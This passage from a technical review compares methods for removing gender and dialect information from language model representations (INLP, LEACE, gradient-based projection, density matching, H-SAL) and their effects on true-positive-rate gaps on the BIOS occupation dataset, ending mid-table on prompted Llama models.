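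Erasure can still narrow the gap in practice because real classifiers tend to exaggerate the differences between occupations. For example, a classifier might find 81 of the 90 women (90%) but only 6 of the 10 men (60%). If hiding gender makes it slightly less likely to label women as nurses and more likely to label men as nurses, it might find 72 women and 8 men, which is 80% of each. The gap would then be zero, although the classifier would still correctly identify nine times as many women as men. Pushing it further towards parity would open a gap in favour of men. On BIOS, erasure generally stops well before that point. The correlation between the gap and the share of women stayed positive in every experiment above, so the classifiers still tended to be less accurate for each gender in the occupations where it was rare.

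### The parity that LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* proves that a representation *X* is linearly guarded for a group attribute *Z* exactly when every linear predictor *f*(*x*) = *b* + *Ax* satisfies

E[*f*(*X*) | *Z* = *z*] = E[*f*(*X*)] for every group *z*

In a classifier with a linear last layer, this makes the average score for each occupation the same for women and men. The paper calls this property statistical parity, but it applies to the raw scores before softmax, so the average probabilities can still differ, as can the shares of women and men who receive a given label. The average scores are exactly equal only on the data used to calculate the group means, and approximately equal on new biographies.

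Equal average scores are compatible with a large TPR gap, because most of the people in each average do not belong to the occupation. Suppose that the classifier labels anyone with a score above zero as a nurse, and that the average scores are as follows:

| | Nurses | Everyone else | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (9% nurses) | 5 | −3.71 | −2.93 |
| Men (1% nurses) | 4 | −3 | −2.93 |

The guarantee holds even though women who are nurses score, on average, a point higher than men who are nurses. If scores vary equally around both averages, more of the men will score below zero, so the classifier will miss more of them. The lower scores of the other women offset this difference but change few decisions, because most of those women were already far below the threshold.

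Fitting the erasure within occupations comes closer to what the TPR gap measures, and the INLP experiments of 2020 did this. If male and female nurses have the same mean representation, they also have the same average score for "nurse". Their true positive rates can still differ, because one group's scores may be more spread out.

### When the group is a useful shortcut

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on tweets in 2020, controlling how well group membership predicted the label. The task was to tell positive from negative tweets, and the groups were tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. Both dialects and both labels were always equally common overall. The researchers varied only the share of positive tweets written in African American English, and the share among negative tweets was always 100% minus that. They trained a small network on top of the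 DeepMoji model, erased dialect from the network's hidden layer and retrained the last layer.

| African American English among positive tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the 80% condition, dialect strongly predicted the label. Erasing it removed two thirds of the gap but also lowered accuracy by 17 points. In the 50% condition, dialect did not help predict the label, and erasing it reduced the gap of 0.19 by only 0.03.

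In the first row, statistical parity and equal opportunity do not conflict, because both groups contain the same share of positive tweets and a perfect classifier would satisfy both. The remaining gap therefore needs another explanation. The network may represent one dialect less well, for example because DeepMoji was trained on fewer tweets in that dialect. Erasure addresses the part of a gap that arises when a classifier uses the group as a shortcut, but it cannot improve how well the network represents a dialect.

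### Why fine-tuned models respond less

One possible reason for the weak effect on fine-tuned models is that they contain less gender information to remove. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, tested whether fine-tuning reduces this information. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models on BIOS for five epochs (passes through the training data) and measured how easily a probe could learn gender from each layer before and after.

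Their measure is based on data compression. A probe learns from a small block of biographies and predicts gender in the next block, with a penalty for each wrong or uncertain prediction. It then learns from both blocks, predicts a third, and so on. The penalties add up to the length of a code for transmitting all the gender labels, which the researchers compare with the length of a code that uses no information from the biographies. If the probe learns quickly, the labels compress well. In the last layer of the smaller pre-trained BERT, the probe's code was about 1/23 as long as the other code.

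Fine-tuning sharply reduced this compression in every model, especially in the last layers, where it had been highest. In many cases, compression fell below that of a network fine-tuned the same way from random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuning redirects the representation towards the task.

This finding is compatible with the 97% probe accuracy that Ravfogel and colleagues measured, because a probe trained on a large collection of biographies can accurately recover a faint signal that it would learn poorly from a few hundred. But the last layer can still use a signal that a linear probe recovers 97% of the time, so the drop in compression does not by itself explain why removing the signal had so little effect. Failed erasure does not explain it either, because erasure did hide gender in the fine-tuned model. In *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word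 Pairs* (2024), Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues applied INLP to BERT models fine-tuned for other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. INLP removed most of what a linear probe could learn about occupational stereotypes from those models too, but they did not measure TPR gaps.

The fine-tuned model's last layer may have made little use of the gender direction even before it was erased. A frozen BERT has not learned to extract evidence about occupations, so its last layer receives only a general summary of the text and may rely on gender when the evidence is weak. A fine-tuned BERT provides better evidence, and its accuracy on BIOS is about six points higher. The erasure experiment partly supports this explanation, because removing the gender direction from the fine-tuned model barely changed either accuracy or the gap. The test is imperfect because the researchers also retrained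 the last layer, which could have compensated for the loss.

Another explanation is that the earlier layers have already used gender. Fine-tuning adjusts all twelve layers, and any of them can combine "she" with the rest of the text. At the last layer, the vector for a woman surgeon's biography may therefore lie closer to those of physicians or nurses than a male surgeon's would. This difference lies along the directions that separate occupations, so removing the gender direction leaves it in place. Removing the occupation directions would destroy the information needed for the task.

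In the word-count classifier, by contrast, the words feed directly into the last layer. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues examined how INLP had changed this classifier's weights and found that the four most affected words were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". Erasure could act directly on the gendered words because there were no earlier layers to use them first.

None of these BIOS experiments tested the idea directly, which would require erasing gender at every layer of a fine-tuned classifier and then measuring the TPR gap. *LEACE* describes a procedure for this that fits an erasure map to the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the second, fits a new map there, and continues to the last layer. The researchers used it only to study how language models rely on parts of speech. They also suggest building it into fine-tuning, but warn that the network might learn to encode the attribute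 in a nonlinear form that linear maps miss.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar propose instead that much of the remaining bias originates in the last layer, because fine-tuning reduces the gender information below it. They did not test this. In the simplest version of their explanation, the last layer extracts gender directly from the representation. The results of Ravfogel and colleagues count against that version, because the gap was almost as large after R-LACE, when a new last layer could no longer extract gender this way. A last layer also gives identical vectors the same label, so it can produce a TPR gap only if the vectors of men and women in the same occupation differ in some way.

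The last layer can still affect the gap because its weights determine which differences between male and female surgeons change the prediction, even if those differences arise in earlier layers. Orgad and colleagues found signs that balancing the training data stops the last layer from using gender information that remains in the representation.

Finally, some of the gap may come from differences between men's and women's biographies. If women surgeons wrote less about operations and more about teaching than men did, a classifier with no access to gender would still miss more of the women. Such differences could limit how much erasing gender narrows the gap in any model. They would explain the difference between frozen and fine-tuned models only if fine-tuning had already removed most of the bias from using gender as a shortcut. These experiments did not measure whether it had.

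### Debiasing that makes gender clearer

Debiasing can even widen the gap. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word, on BIOS. They kept its static word vectors fixed during training and compared the original vectors with two debiased versions.

The standard method finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes it from words that are supposed to be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from gendered words. The stronger version removes the direction from every word in the vocabulary. Both methods also equalise pairs of words so that they differ only in gender, which in the stronger version gives "he" and "she" the same vector. The gaps below are mean absolute gaps across occupations, so they are not comparable with the root mean square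 figures above.

| Word vectors | Accuracy | Average TPR gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Original, gendered words removed from text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard debiasing increased the gap by 31% (the paper's text gives 20%, which does not match its table). Prost and colleagues explain this by how far each word's vector points along the gender direction. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In the original vectors, their small, irregular gender components add up to noise that obscures the few gendered words, so the average over a biography only weakly indicates the person's gender. Debiasing sets these components to zero for neutral words, which makes the signal from "he" and "she" stand out.

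Strong debiasing avoids this problem, and it matched the effect of deleting gendered words with much less loss of accuracy. But it needed both of its steps, which are removing the gender direction from every word and equalising the pairs. The first step alone increased the gap to 0.103, while the second alone reduced it to 0.080. This is probably because "he" and "she" also differ in other directions, which a network with several layers can learn to use. Prost and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

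Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar conflict between measures in BERT. Higher unit dropout during additional training improved the smaller BERT's scores on two upstream stereotype tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but the compression of gender in the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. For the larger BERT, they also tested a version whose developers had used counterfactual data augmentation from the start of pre-training. This reduced the compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying the same method after pre-training reduced it only to 20.34. They did not fine-tune the debiased models on BIOS, so these figures concern encoded gender and not the gap in errors.

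A more recent test of linear erasure also found it unreliable. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) applied SAL to language model representations of data from four online question-and-answer communities. Erasing gender increased the TPR gap in three of them and reduced it by 1.7 percentage points in the fourth. In two of the three communities where the gap grew, SAL increased it by 0.5 and 1.5 points, but a randomised control version increased it by nearly as much (0.4 and 1.4 points), so these increases may have little to do with erasing gender. In the third, SAL increased the gap by one point, while the control left it unchanged.

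### Whether word dropout beats erasure

Panda and colleagues report that D-BIAS, their method for masking identity terms and proxy words, outperforms INLP and R-LACE on BIOS. They list a gap of 0.145 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.088 for D-BIAS, 0.113 for INLP and 0.117 or 0.115 for R-LACE. But they note at the end of their appendix that they copied the INLP and R-LACE figures from the 2022 experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues instead of running those methods themselves. In those experiments, the fine-tuned classifier had a gap of 0.123 before erasure.

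Each method therefore needs to be compared with its own baseline:

| Method on fine-tuned BERT | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BIAS | 0.145 | 0.088 | 39% | −1.6 points |
| Random masking of 30% of words | 0.145 | 0.110 | 24% | −0.7 points |
| INLP, 100 directions | 0.123 | 0.113 | 8% | −0.1 points |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 0.123 | 0.115 | 7% | −0.1 points |
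| R-LACE, 1 direction | 0.123 | 0.117 | 5% | 0.0 points |

The mistake in the original table makes erasure look more effective than it was. Against the wrong baseline of 0.145, INLP seems to remove 22% of the gap and R-LACE about 20%. The corrected figures make the advantage of D-BIAS look larger, although D-BIAS also reduces accuracy more. Even random masking reduced the gap more than erasure did.

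INLP removed 48% of the gap in frozen BERT in 2020, and LEACE removed 58% before refitting, both more than the 39% for D-BIAS. Choosing these figures could suggest the opposite conclusion, but they come from classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 77%, compared with 84% for D-BIAS. The results are also easy to confuse because the frozen BERT of 2022 happens to have the same initial gap, 0.145, as the fine-tuned BERT of Panda and colleagues.

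The corrected percentages are still not a controlled comparison, because the two teams trained BERT differently. Ravfogel and colleagues used 30,000 batches of ten biographies, a little more than one pass through the training data. Panda and colleagues trained for up to five passes with a different optimiser and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Longer training may increase the gap, as Kaneko and colleagues found for bias on BIOS, and a more biased model gives any method more bias to remove. The texts may also have differed, since the biographies Ravfogel and colleagues used apparently contained pronouns and it is unclear whether those in the D-BIAS baseline did.

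A fair test would apply erasure and D-BIAS to the same biographies, with the same pronouns, training schedule and random seeds. Erasure would start from the ordinary fine-tuned models that serve as the baseline for D-BIAS. Since erasure normally involves retraining the last layer, the test would also need a version with a retrained last layer and no erasure. Removing random directions would be the control for erasure, as masking random words is for D-BIAS. The researchers should choose the masking threshold and the number of directions to remove by the same rule, and compare the gaps at equal accuracy. Otherwise a method could look better just because its developers accepted more mistakes.

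Such a test could include erasure within occupations, which suits the TPR gap better than erasure over the whole dataset. It could also combine the methods, because D-BIAS changes how the lower layers learn and erasure changes what they pass to the last layer. If the earlier layers are where a fine-tuned model uses gender, D-BIAS should keep most of its advantage, and adding erasure to it should help little.

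There is no comparison for toxicity detection, because Panda and colleagues left INLP and R-LACE out of their WIKI experiments. Those methods target attributes with two values, and WIKI has about 50 identity terms. LEACE does not have this restriction and could remove a direction for each term. However, the conflict with parity would be severe, because by the earlier estimate about 58% of the WIKI comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with about 10% of all comments. Giving both sets the same average toxicity score could reduce false alarms, but it could also make the classifier miss more of the abuse directed at gay people.

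## Nonlinear erasure and erasure without group labels

Linear erasure gives men and women the same average representation but can leave every other difference between them in place. Suppose men and women are equally common, and one number in the representation is normally distributed around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 3 for women. A linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from this number, and even the best single threshold is right only 62% of the time. A nonlinear probe can guess "woman" whenever the number is more than 1.57 from zero, which is right 74% of the time. With ten such independent numbers, a rule based on the sum of their squares is right 99% of the time.

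### What linear erasure leaves behind

Real representations contain such differences. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) erased gender from static word vectors, then trained a linear and a nonlinear probe to predict whether a word leans male or female.

| Erasure | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
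| Kernel erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

Kernel erasure solves the same minimax problem as R-LACE, but after a fixed nonlinear transformation of the vectors. It protects poorly against probes that use a different transformation.

The same thing happens in BERT fine-tuned on BIOS, where R-LACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy to near chance. A small neural network still predicted gender with 98.3% accuracy after R-LACE and 97.1% after INLP. Linear erasure may therefore have only a weak effect on the TPR gap in fine-tuned models partly because it leaves some gender information in place.

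### Projecting onto a curved boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection, the method of Iskander and colleagues, extends INLP to neural networks. It trains a network *f* whose score is positive for one gender, negative for the other and zero when it cannot tell. It then moves every representation towards the boundary where the score is zero:

*x*′ = *x* − *f*(*x*) ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖²

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If *f* is linear, removing this direction is exactly the projection in INLP. If *f* is a network, the direction differs from one biography to the next. The method then trains a new network to detect any remaining gender information and repeats the process.

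Following the gradient of the usual training loss instead would work badly, because that gradient is close to zero for the biographies whose gender the probe predicts most confidently. These biographies need to move furthest but would barely move. The method slows the finished classifier down, because every new text has to pass through the whole sequence of trained networks.

| Model and erasure | Nonlinear gender probe | Occupation accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap |
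|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, none | 99.3% | 79.9% | 0.156 |
| Frozen BERT, gradient-based | 69.7% | 78.8% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, none | 98.5% | 85.2% | 0.135 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, INLP | 97.1% | 85.1% | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, gradient-based | 65.5% | 83.7% | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, none | 99.0% | 84.1% | 0.146 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, INLP | 97.7% | 83.8% | 0.142 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, gradient-based | 65.7% | 82.9% | 0.108 |

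In the fine-tuned models, gradient-based projection removed 26% to 28% of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. No other erasure method removed more than 6% of the gap. D-BIAS removed 39% of a slightly larger gap and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so gradient-based projection came much closer to it than linear erasure did.

So editing the last representation can help a fine-tuned classifier, though it is less clear why. The last layer may have relied on gender in a way that linear erasure did not disturb. But a nonlinear probe can also predict gender from differences that earlier layers created between male and female surgeons, and the projection would then shrink those differences too. A control that moved the representations equally far in directions unrelated to gender would show how much of the improvement comes from erasing gender.

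### Matching whole distributions

Gradient-based projection removes only what its successive probes find. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the two groups' entire distributions instead. They search for an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between men and women:

MMD² = E[*k*(*m*, *m*′)] + E[*k*(*w*, *w*′)] − 2E[*k*(*m*, *w*)]

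Here *m* and *m*′ are the projected representations of two random men, *w* and *w*′ those of two random women, and *k* is a measure of closeness that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. If the groups have the same distribution, a man and a woman are on average as close as two people of the same gender, and the discrepancy is zero. With this choice of *k*, it is zero only in that case. In practice, the search was poor at removing strong linear signals, so the better version of the method first equalises the group means with LEACE.

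Saillenfest and Lemberger compared their method with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a network to spread out the representations within each group. All results are for frozen BERT, and chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%.

| Erasure | Nonlinear gender probe | Occupation accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 | 0.84 |
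| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.09 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.01 |

Density matching hid gender almost completely and removed the link between the TPR gaps and the gender balance of occupations, but about half of the gap remained and accuracy fell by 26 points. Some of the reduction in the gap may come from this lower accuracy, because a classifier that labels everyone a professor, for example, has no TPR gap, and one that recognises few people of either gender can have only a small one.

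Keeping 350 dimensions gave a more useful classifier, with 72.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.104. Gradient-based projection reached a slightly smaller gap (0.099) at 78.8% accuracy, even though a probe could still predict gender 70% of the time. The two papers split the data differently, but their unedited classifiers had the same gap and nearly the same accuracy, so the comparison is reasonable. It suggests that removing the last traces of gender lowers accuracy a lot and does little to reduce the gap.

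How much task accuracy is lost to erasure depends on how closely the group and the label are related. On tweets in two dialects, with positive and negative sentiment equally common in both, FaRM lowered a dialect probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7% and the TPR gap from 0.150 to 0.071. Sentiment accuracy fell by only two points.

### Deleting components, and a limit on complete erasure

In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) split the representations of fine-tuned models into 20 components and delete those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. To rank the components, they train one small network to predict gender and another to predict occupation. They then randomly weaken each component and measure how much of the variation in each network's output comes from that component.

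In RoBERTa, one component had an importance of 32% for gender and only 5% for occupation, so it is an easy choice for deletion. It responded to words such as "she" and "his". Another had 16% for gender and 12% for occupation, and reflected occupations with a skewed gender balance, such as dietitian and software engineer. Jourdan and colleagues argue that no probe, however complex, can recover what they delete. This is true of the deleted components, but a component like the second has to be kept or deleted as a whole, and keeping it also keeps whatever it reveals about gender.

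Their figures also imply a limit for every erasure method on BIOS. Guessing the more common gender in a person's occupation is correct 62% of the time. Applying the same rule to the classifier's predicted occupation is correct at least 62% of the time minus the classifier's error rate. If erasure is complete, no guess based on the representation, including this one, can be correct more often than the larger group's share, about 54%. The classifier must therefore be wrong for at least 8% of the biographies.

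Density matching, FaRM and KRaM lost around 25 points, and most of that loss must come from the methods themselves. BERT's error rate on BIOS is already 15% to 20%, so this limit cannot explain a loss that large.

### Measuring independence directly

Two variables can be strongly related but have almost no correlation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti) gives an example where the correlation is 0.03 but rises to 0.88 after suitable transformations of both variables. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures covariance across a very large family of such transformations, and is zero only if the variables are independent.

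Obliviator trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and gender while raising the HSIC between its output and the original representation. A supervised version also uses the occupation labels. The two aims conflict, and training for both in a single stage gave poor, oscillating results, so Akbari and colleagues erase gender gradually. After each round of training, they select the functions of the output that share most with the information to be kept and have no covariance with gender, then start the next round from these.

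Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep the HSIC penalty on gender but preserve the other information in a simpler way. An encoder turns each representation *x* into a code *z* of 512 numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild *x* from *z* and the person's gender *c*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *d*(*z*, *c*)‖² + λ HSIC(*z*, *c*)

The decoder receives the gender separately, so the code *z* only has to contain the other information needed for a good reconstruction. After training, the occupation classifier uses *z* alone.

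The guarantee applies to the ideal case, in which the code *z* is independent of gender and *x* can be reconstructed perfectly from *z* and gender. Given independence, the information *z* carries about *x* equals H(*X* | *C*) − H(*X* | *Z*, *C*), where H(*X* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the representation that remains once gender is known. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so *z* carries H(*X* | *C*), the most that any gender-independent code computed from *x* can carry.

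Simai and colleagues interpret this as keeping everything except gender, which further assumes that gender is independent of the rest of the biography's content. The assumption fails on BIOS because that content includes occupation, which is related to gender. They tested the consequences in a simulation with three hidden numbers, one of which they made increasingly dependent on the group. Probes for the group stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained recoverable from the code, while the related one gradually disappeared.

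In practice, training does not reach perfect independence either. On tweets, a statistical test never detected a link between code and dialect in samples of 1,000, but with samples of 5,000 it detected one in 10 of 20 cases for one task and 13 of 20 for the other.

Even so, the method preserves far more information about occupations than Obliviator does. The table gives approximate occupation accuracies for frozen models at about the same level of leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without occupation labels.

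| Frozen model | Nonlinear gender probe | Conditional autoencoder | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, accuracy was 81% for BERT, 85% for DeepSeek and 83% for Llama. Obliviator's method therefore caused part of the accuracy loss that the paper's title calls a "cost". The figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

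### Leakage results and fairness claims

Papers on nonlinear erasure often present lower leakage as greater fairness, but not all of them measure the errors that would support this. Iskander and colleagues report TPR gaps for BIOS alongside leakage and accuracy, as do Saillenfest and Lemberger. Akbari and colleagues also include fairness results for BIOS. Jourdan and colleagues compare only leakage and occupation accuracy, so their experiments show that TaCo hides gender but don't test whether it leads to more equal treatment of women surgeons.

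Simai and colleagues report a TPR gap after erasure only for tweet sentiment. At a gap of about 0.04, accuracy was roughly 70%, compared with barely 60% for Obliviator without task labels. For BIOS, they report gaps from a different experiment, in which the decoder turned women's representations into men's before a fixed classifier predicted the occupation. They compared this with shifting women's representations by the difference between the two group means.

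| Frozen model | Gap after shifting the mean | Gap after decoding as a man |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek | 0.115 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

Accuracy was also within 0.6 points in each pair. The nonlinear method was hardly better than subtracting a vector at reducing the gap in errors. This experiment converted gender instead of erasing it, so the autoencoder's codes could still produce smaller gaps, but their low leakage isn't evidence that they would. Simai and colleagues write that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

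### Erasure without group labels

All these methods need to know the group of every person in the training data, which companies often do not record and may not be allowed to. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* introduces H-SAL, a version of SAL that uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. H-SAL replaces each group label with a language model's representation *h* of the person's profile text, and computes

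Ω = (1/*n*) Σ *xᵢhᵢ*ᵀ

Like SAL, H-SAL then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions of strongest joint variation, and it removes the top 50. If profiles reveal where people live and what they do, one round of erasure can reduce several biases.

This depends on an overlap between the part of a text that varies with its author's profile and the part that varies with the author's gender, and that overlap may not exist. The researchers prove a lower bound on the link between text and group, but even in the best case the bound is uninformative unless the profile correlates strongly with both the text and the group (above 0.71 if the two correlations are equal).

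They tested the method on four communities of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The classifier predicted from a question and an answer whether users had rated the answer as helpful. Nobody who wrote answers in the training data appeared in the test data. The table gives TPR gaps in percentage points before and after H-SAL, averaged over BERT and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

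| Attribute | Stack Overflow | Mathematics | Super User | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of display name | 4.9 → 1.3 | 4.8 → 1.6 | 4.1 → 2.9 | 9.9 → 6.2 |
| Country | 11.5 → 2.0 | 9.7 → 4.2 | 7.0 → 3.5 | 10.1 → 9.4 |
| Reputation on the site | 8.6 → 0.3 | 11.8 → 1.7 | 8.8 → 3.2 | 9.8 → 4.9 |
| Engagement | 7.7 → 0.5 | 8.5 → 1.8 | 8.4 → 3.6 | 9.6 → 6.5 |
| Gender | 0.3 → 1.5 | 2.8 → 1.4 | 11.6 → 10.4 | 9.9 → 9.5 |

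Removing 50 random directions never changed a gap by more than two points, so the profiles caused most of the larger reductions. H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. It often reduced gaps as much as SAL did with the true labels, or more. For country on Stack Overflow, for example, H-SAL left a gap of 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for SAL. But in this comparison H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only as many as each attribute required.

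Gender is the exception, with weak results that the researchers attribute to a lack of bias to remove. That explanation fits Stack Overflow but not Super User or English, where the gender gaps were among the largest in the table. On Super User, the gap was 10.4 points after H-SAL and 10.7 after random removal. Uninformative profiles cannot be the whole explanation, because SAL did not reliably narrow the gap even with gender labels. The labels may be part of the problem, since the researchers inferred gender by matching display names to a list of baby names. The classifiers in the gender experiments were also poor, with accuracies of 54% to 59% where guessing gives 50%.

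A team without group labels also cannot measure the TPR gap, which the researchers could do because they kept their labels for evaluation. The team can use the singular values or the loss of accuracy to choose the number of directions, but it cannot tell whether its classifier ended up like the one for reputation or the one for gender. Even a small labelled test set would help the team check this.

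### Many groups and toxic comments

Most of this work concerns attributes with two values. Density matching also worked on word vectors in three classes (male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral), reducing a probe's accuracy from 100% to 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. The identity terms in WIKI are harder to handle because some are rare and a comment can contain several.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) gives each group *i* its own reversible map *fᵢ*, which turns that group's representations into a standard normal distribution. The algorithm repeatedly rotates the data, replaces each number with its rank within the group, and converts the ranks into values from a normal curve. All groups end up with the same distribution, so the transformed representations no longer reveal the group. In theory, this works for any number of groups. Applying one group's map and then the inverse of another's,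 *fⱼ*⁻¹(*fᵢ*(*x*)), produces a counterfactual representation, such as that of a man's biography as if it were about a woman.

The system must predict a new text's group to choose the right map, and Saillenfest shows that wrong predictions prevent the distributions from matching exactly. Detecting the group would be easy on WIKI, where the term is in the text. Texts about more than one group would be harder to handle because each text goes through only one map. A comment about Black Muslims would have to count as one group or the other, or as a group of its own.

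Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest handling several attributes by adding a separate discrepancy term for each, which allows for overlaps. Rare terms would still be a problem because the discrepancy is harder to estimate from fewer texts. For this reason, they prefer batches of at least 8,192 texts when erasing gender. By Dixon and colleagues' counts, a WIKI batch of that size would contain about five comments with the word "queer", too few to estimate a distribution over hundreds of dimensions.

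Iskander and colleagues, Saillenfest and Lemberger, and Simai and colleagues do not test this case. They erase gender or dialect, and when Simai and colleagues use toxicity data, they try to remove toxicity itself from a text generator. That experiment does illustrate how a concept can be tied to content worth keeping. A prompt's topic alone predicted whether it was toxic 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so removing every trace of toxicity would also have removed part of the topic.

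## Debiasing large generative models that classify text

The methods described so far need labelled training text, a training run, or a last layer that can be refitted to edited representations. A large instruction-following model can classify text without any of these. For example, the user sends it a biography, a list of 28 occupations and a request to pick one, and the most probable answer becomes the label. There is no task data to scrub or mask, and the prompt replaces the trained last layer. If the model runs on another company's servers, the user cannot edit its representations either.

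A large generative model goes through more kinds of training than BERT. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, then train it on preferences between answers, and often on tasks whose answers a program can check. Any of these later stages can change the model's bias, although none specifically trains it to sort biographies.

### Prompted models on BIOS

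In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two Llama models to name the occupation of the person in each biography from a reduced version of BIOS. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had a root mean square TPR gap of 28.5 percentage points and an accuracy of 72.4%. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, had a gap of 25.6 points and an accuracy of 71.5%. Panda and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT had a smaller gap, 14.5 points, and a higher accuracy, 86%.

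The comparison is rough. The biographies differed, and pronouns may have been treated differently. BERT had also been trained on a large set of labelled biographies that showed how BIOS distinguishes, say, professors from teachers, while a prompted model has only the names of the occupations. A small test set can also inflate the gap. With ten men and ten women in an occupation and a true positive rate of 70% for both, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 20 points. But one treatment that Lin and colleagues tested reduced the gap from 28.5 points to 6.5, which would be very unlikely if chance accounted for most of the original gap.

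Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, ran a larger test. They gave 30,000 BIOS biographies to 16 open instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters, and allowed only the 28 occupation names as answers. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%, so even the best model was less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT, which has a small fraction of the parameters.

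Their gap measures how much the predicted occupations of men and women differ overall (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares). For the ten models with an accuracy above 60%, it was between 20.7 and 27.7 points. These figures aren't comparable with the TPR gaps above because they measure departures from statistical parity, which even a perfect classifier would show. The smallest gap, 13.3 points, came from a model with an accuracy of only 28.7%.

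### Prompts and neuron-level edits

The easiest remedy is to prompt the model to be fair. Lin and colleagues tested three ways to do this. Prefix prompting adds an instruction to be fair or a role to play. Self-debiasing first asks the model which answers rely on invalid assumptions, then asks it to choose an answer. DDP bases its prompts on a causal diagram of how training data come to link social groups with decisions.

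Their own method changes the model's internal values instead. It works on the vector that enters the projection layer, the last layer, which turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Each number in the vector counts as a neuron. The method has three steps:

1. Find words that trigger stereotypes. A program inserts candidate words into sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is …" and keeps those for which the model's prediction is most lopsided. For gender, Llama 3.1's list included "gentle", "nurturing" and "cheerleader".
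2. Score each neuron *j* by its contribution to a measure of bias *B*. The program raises the neuron from zero to its actual value *h*ⱼ and adds up its effect on *B* along the way: score(*j*) = *h*ⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂*B*/∂*h*ⱼ)(α*h*ⱼ) dα.
3. Set the highest-scoring neurons to a constant for every input.

The two versions of the method differ in *B*. Forward attribution measures how confidently the model infers a group from a stereotyped word. Backward attribution measures how much the model's choice of stereotyped words changes with the group stated in the sentence.

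The comparison also included two older methods. Auto-Debias fine-tunes the model using prompts chosen to expose its bias, and IG² suppresses neurons that contribute to the difference in probability between two groups. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Treatment | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: TPR gap | Llama 3.2: accuracy | Llama 3.2: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 28.5 | 71.5% | 25.6 |
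| Prefix prompting | 73.7% | 28.9 | 70.5% | 30.9 |
| Self-debiasing | 76.5% | 25.9 | 70.7% | 30.2 |
| DDP | 77.1% | 30.4 | 54.9% | 29.1 |
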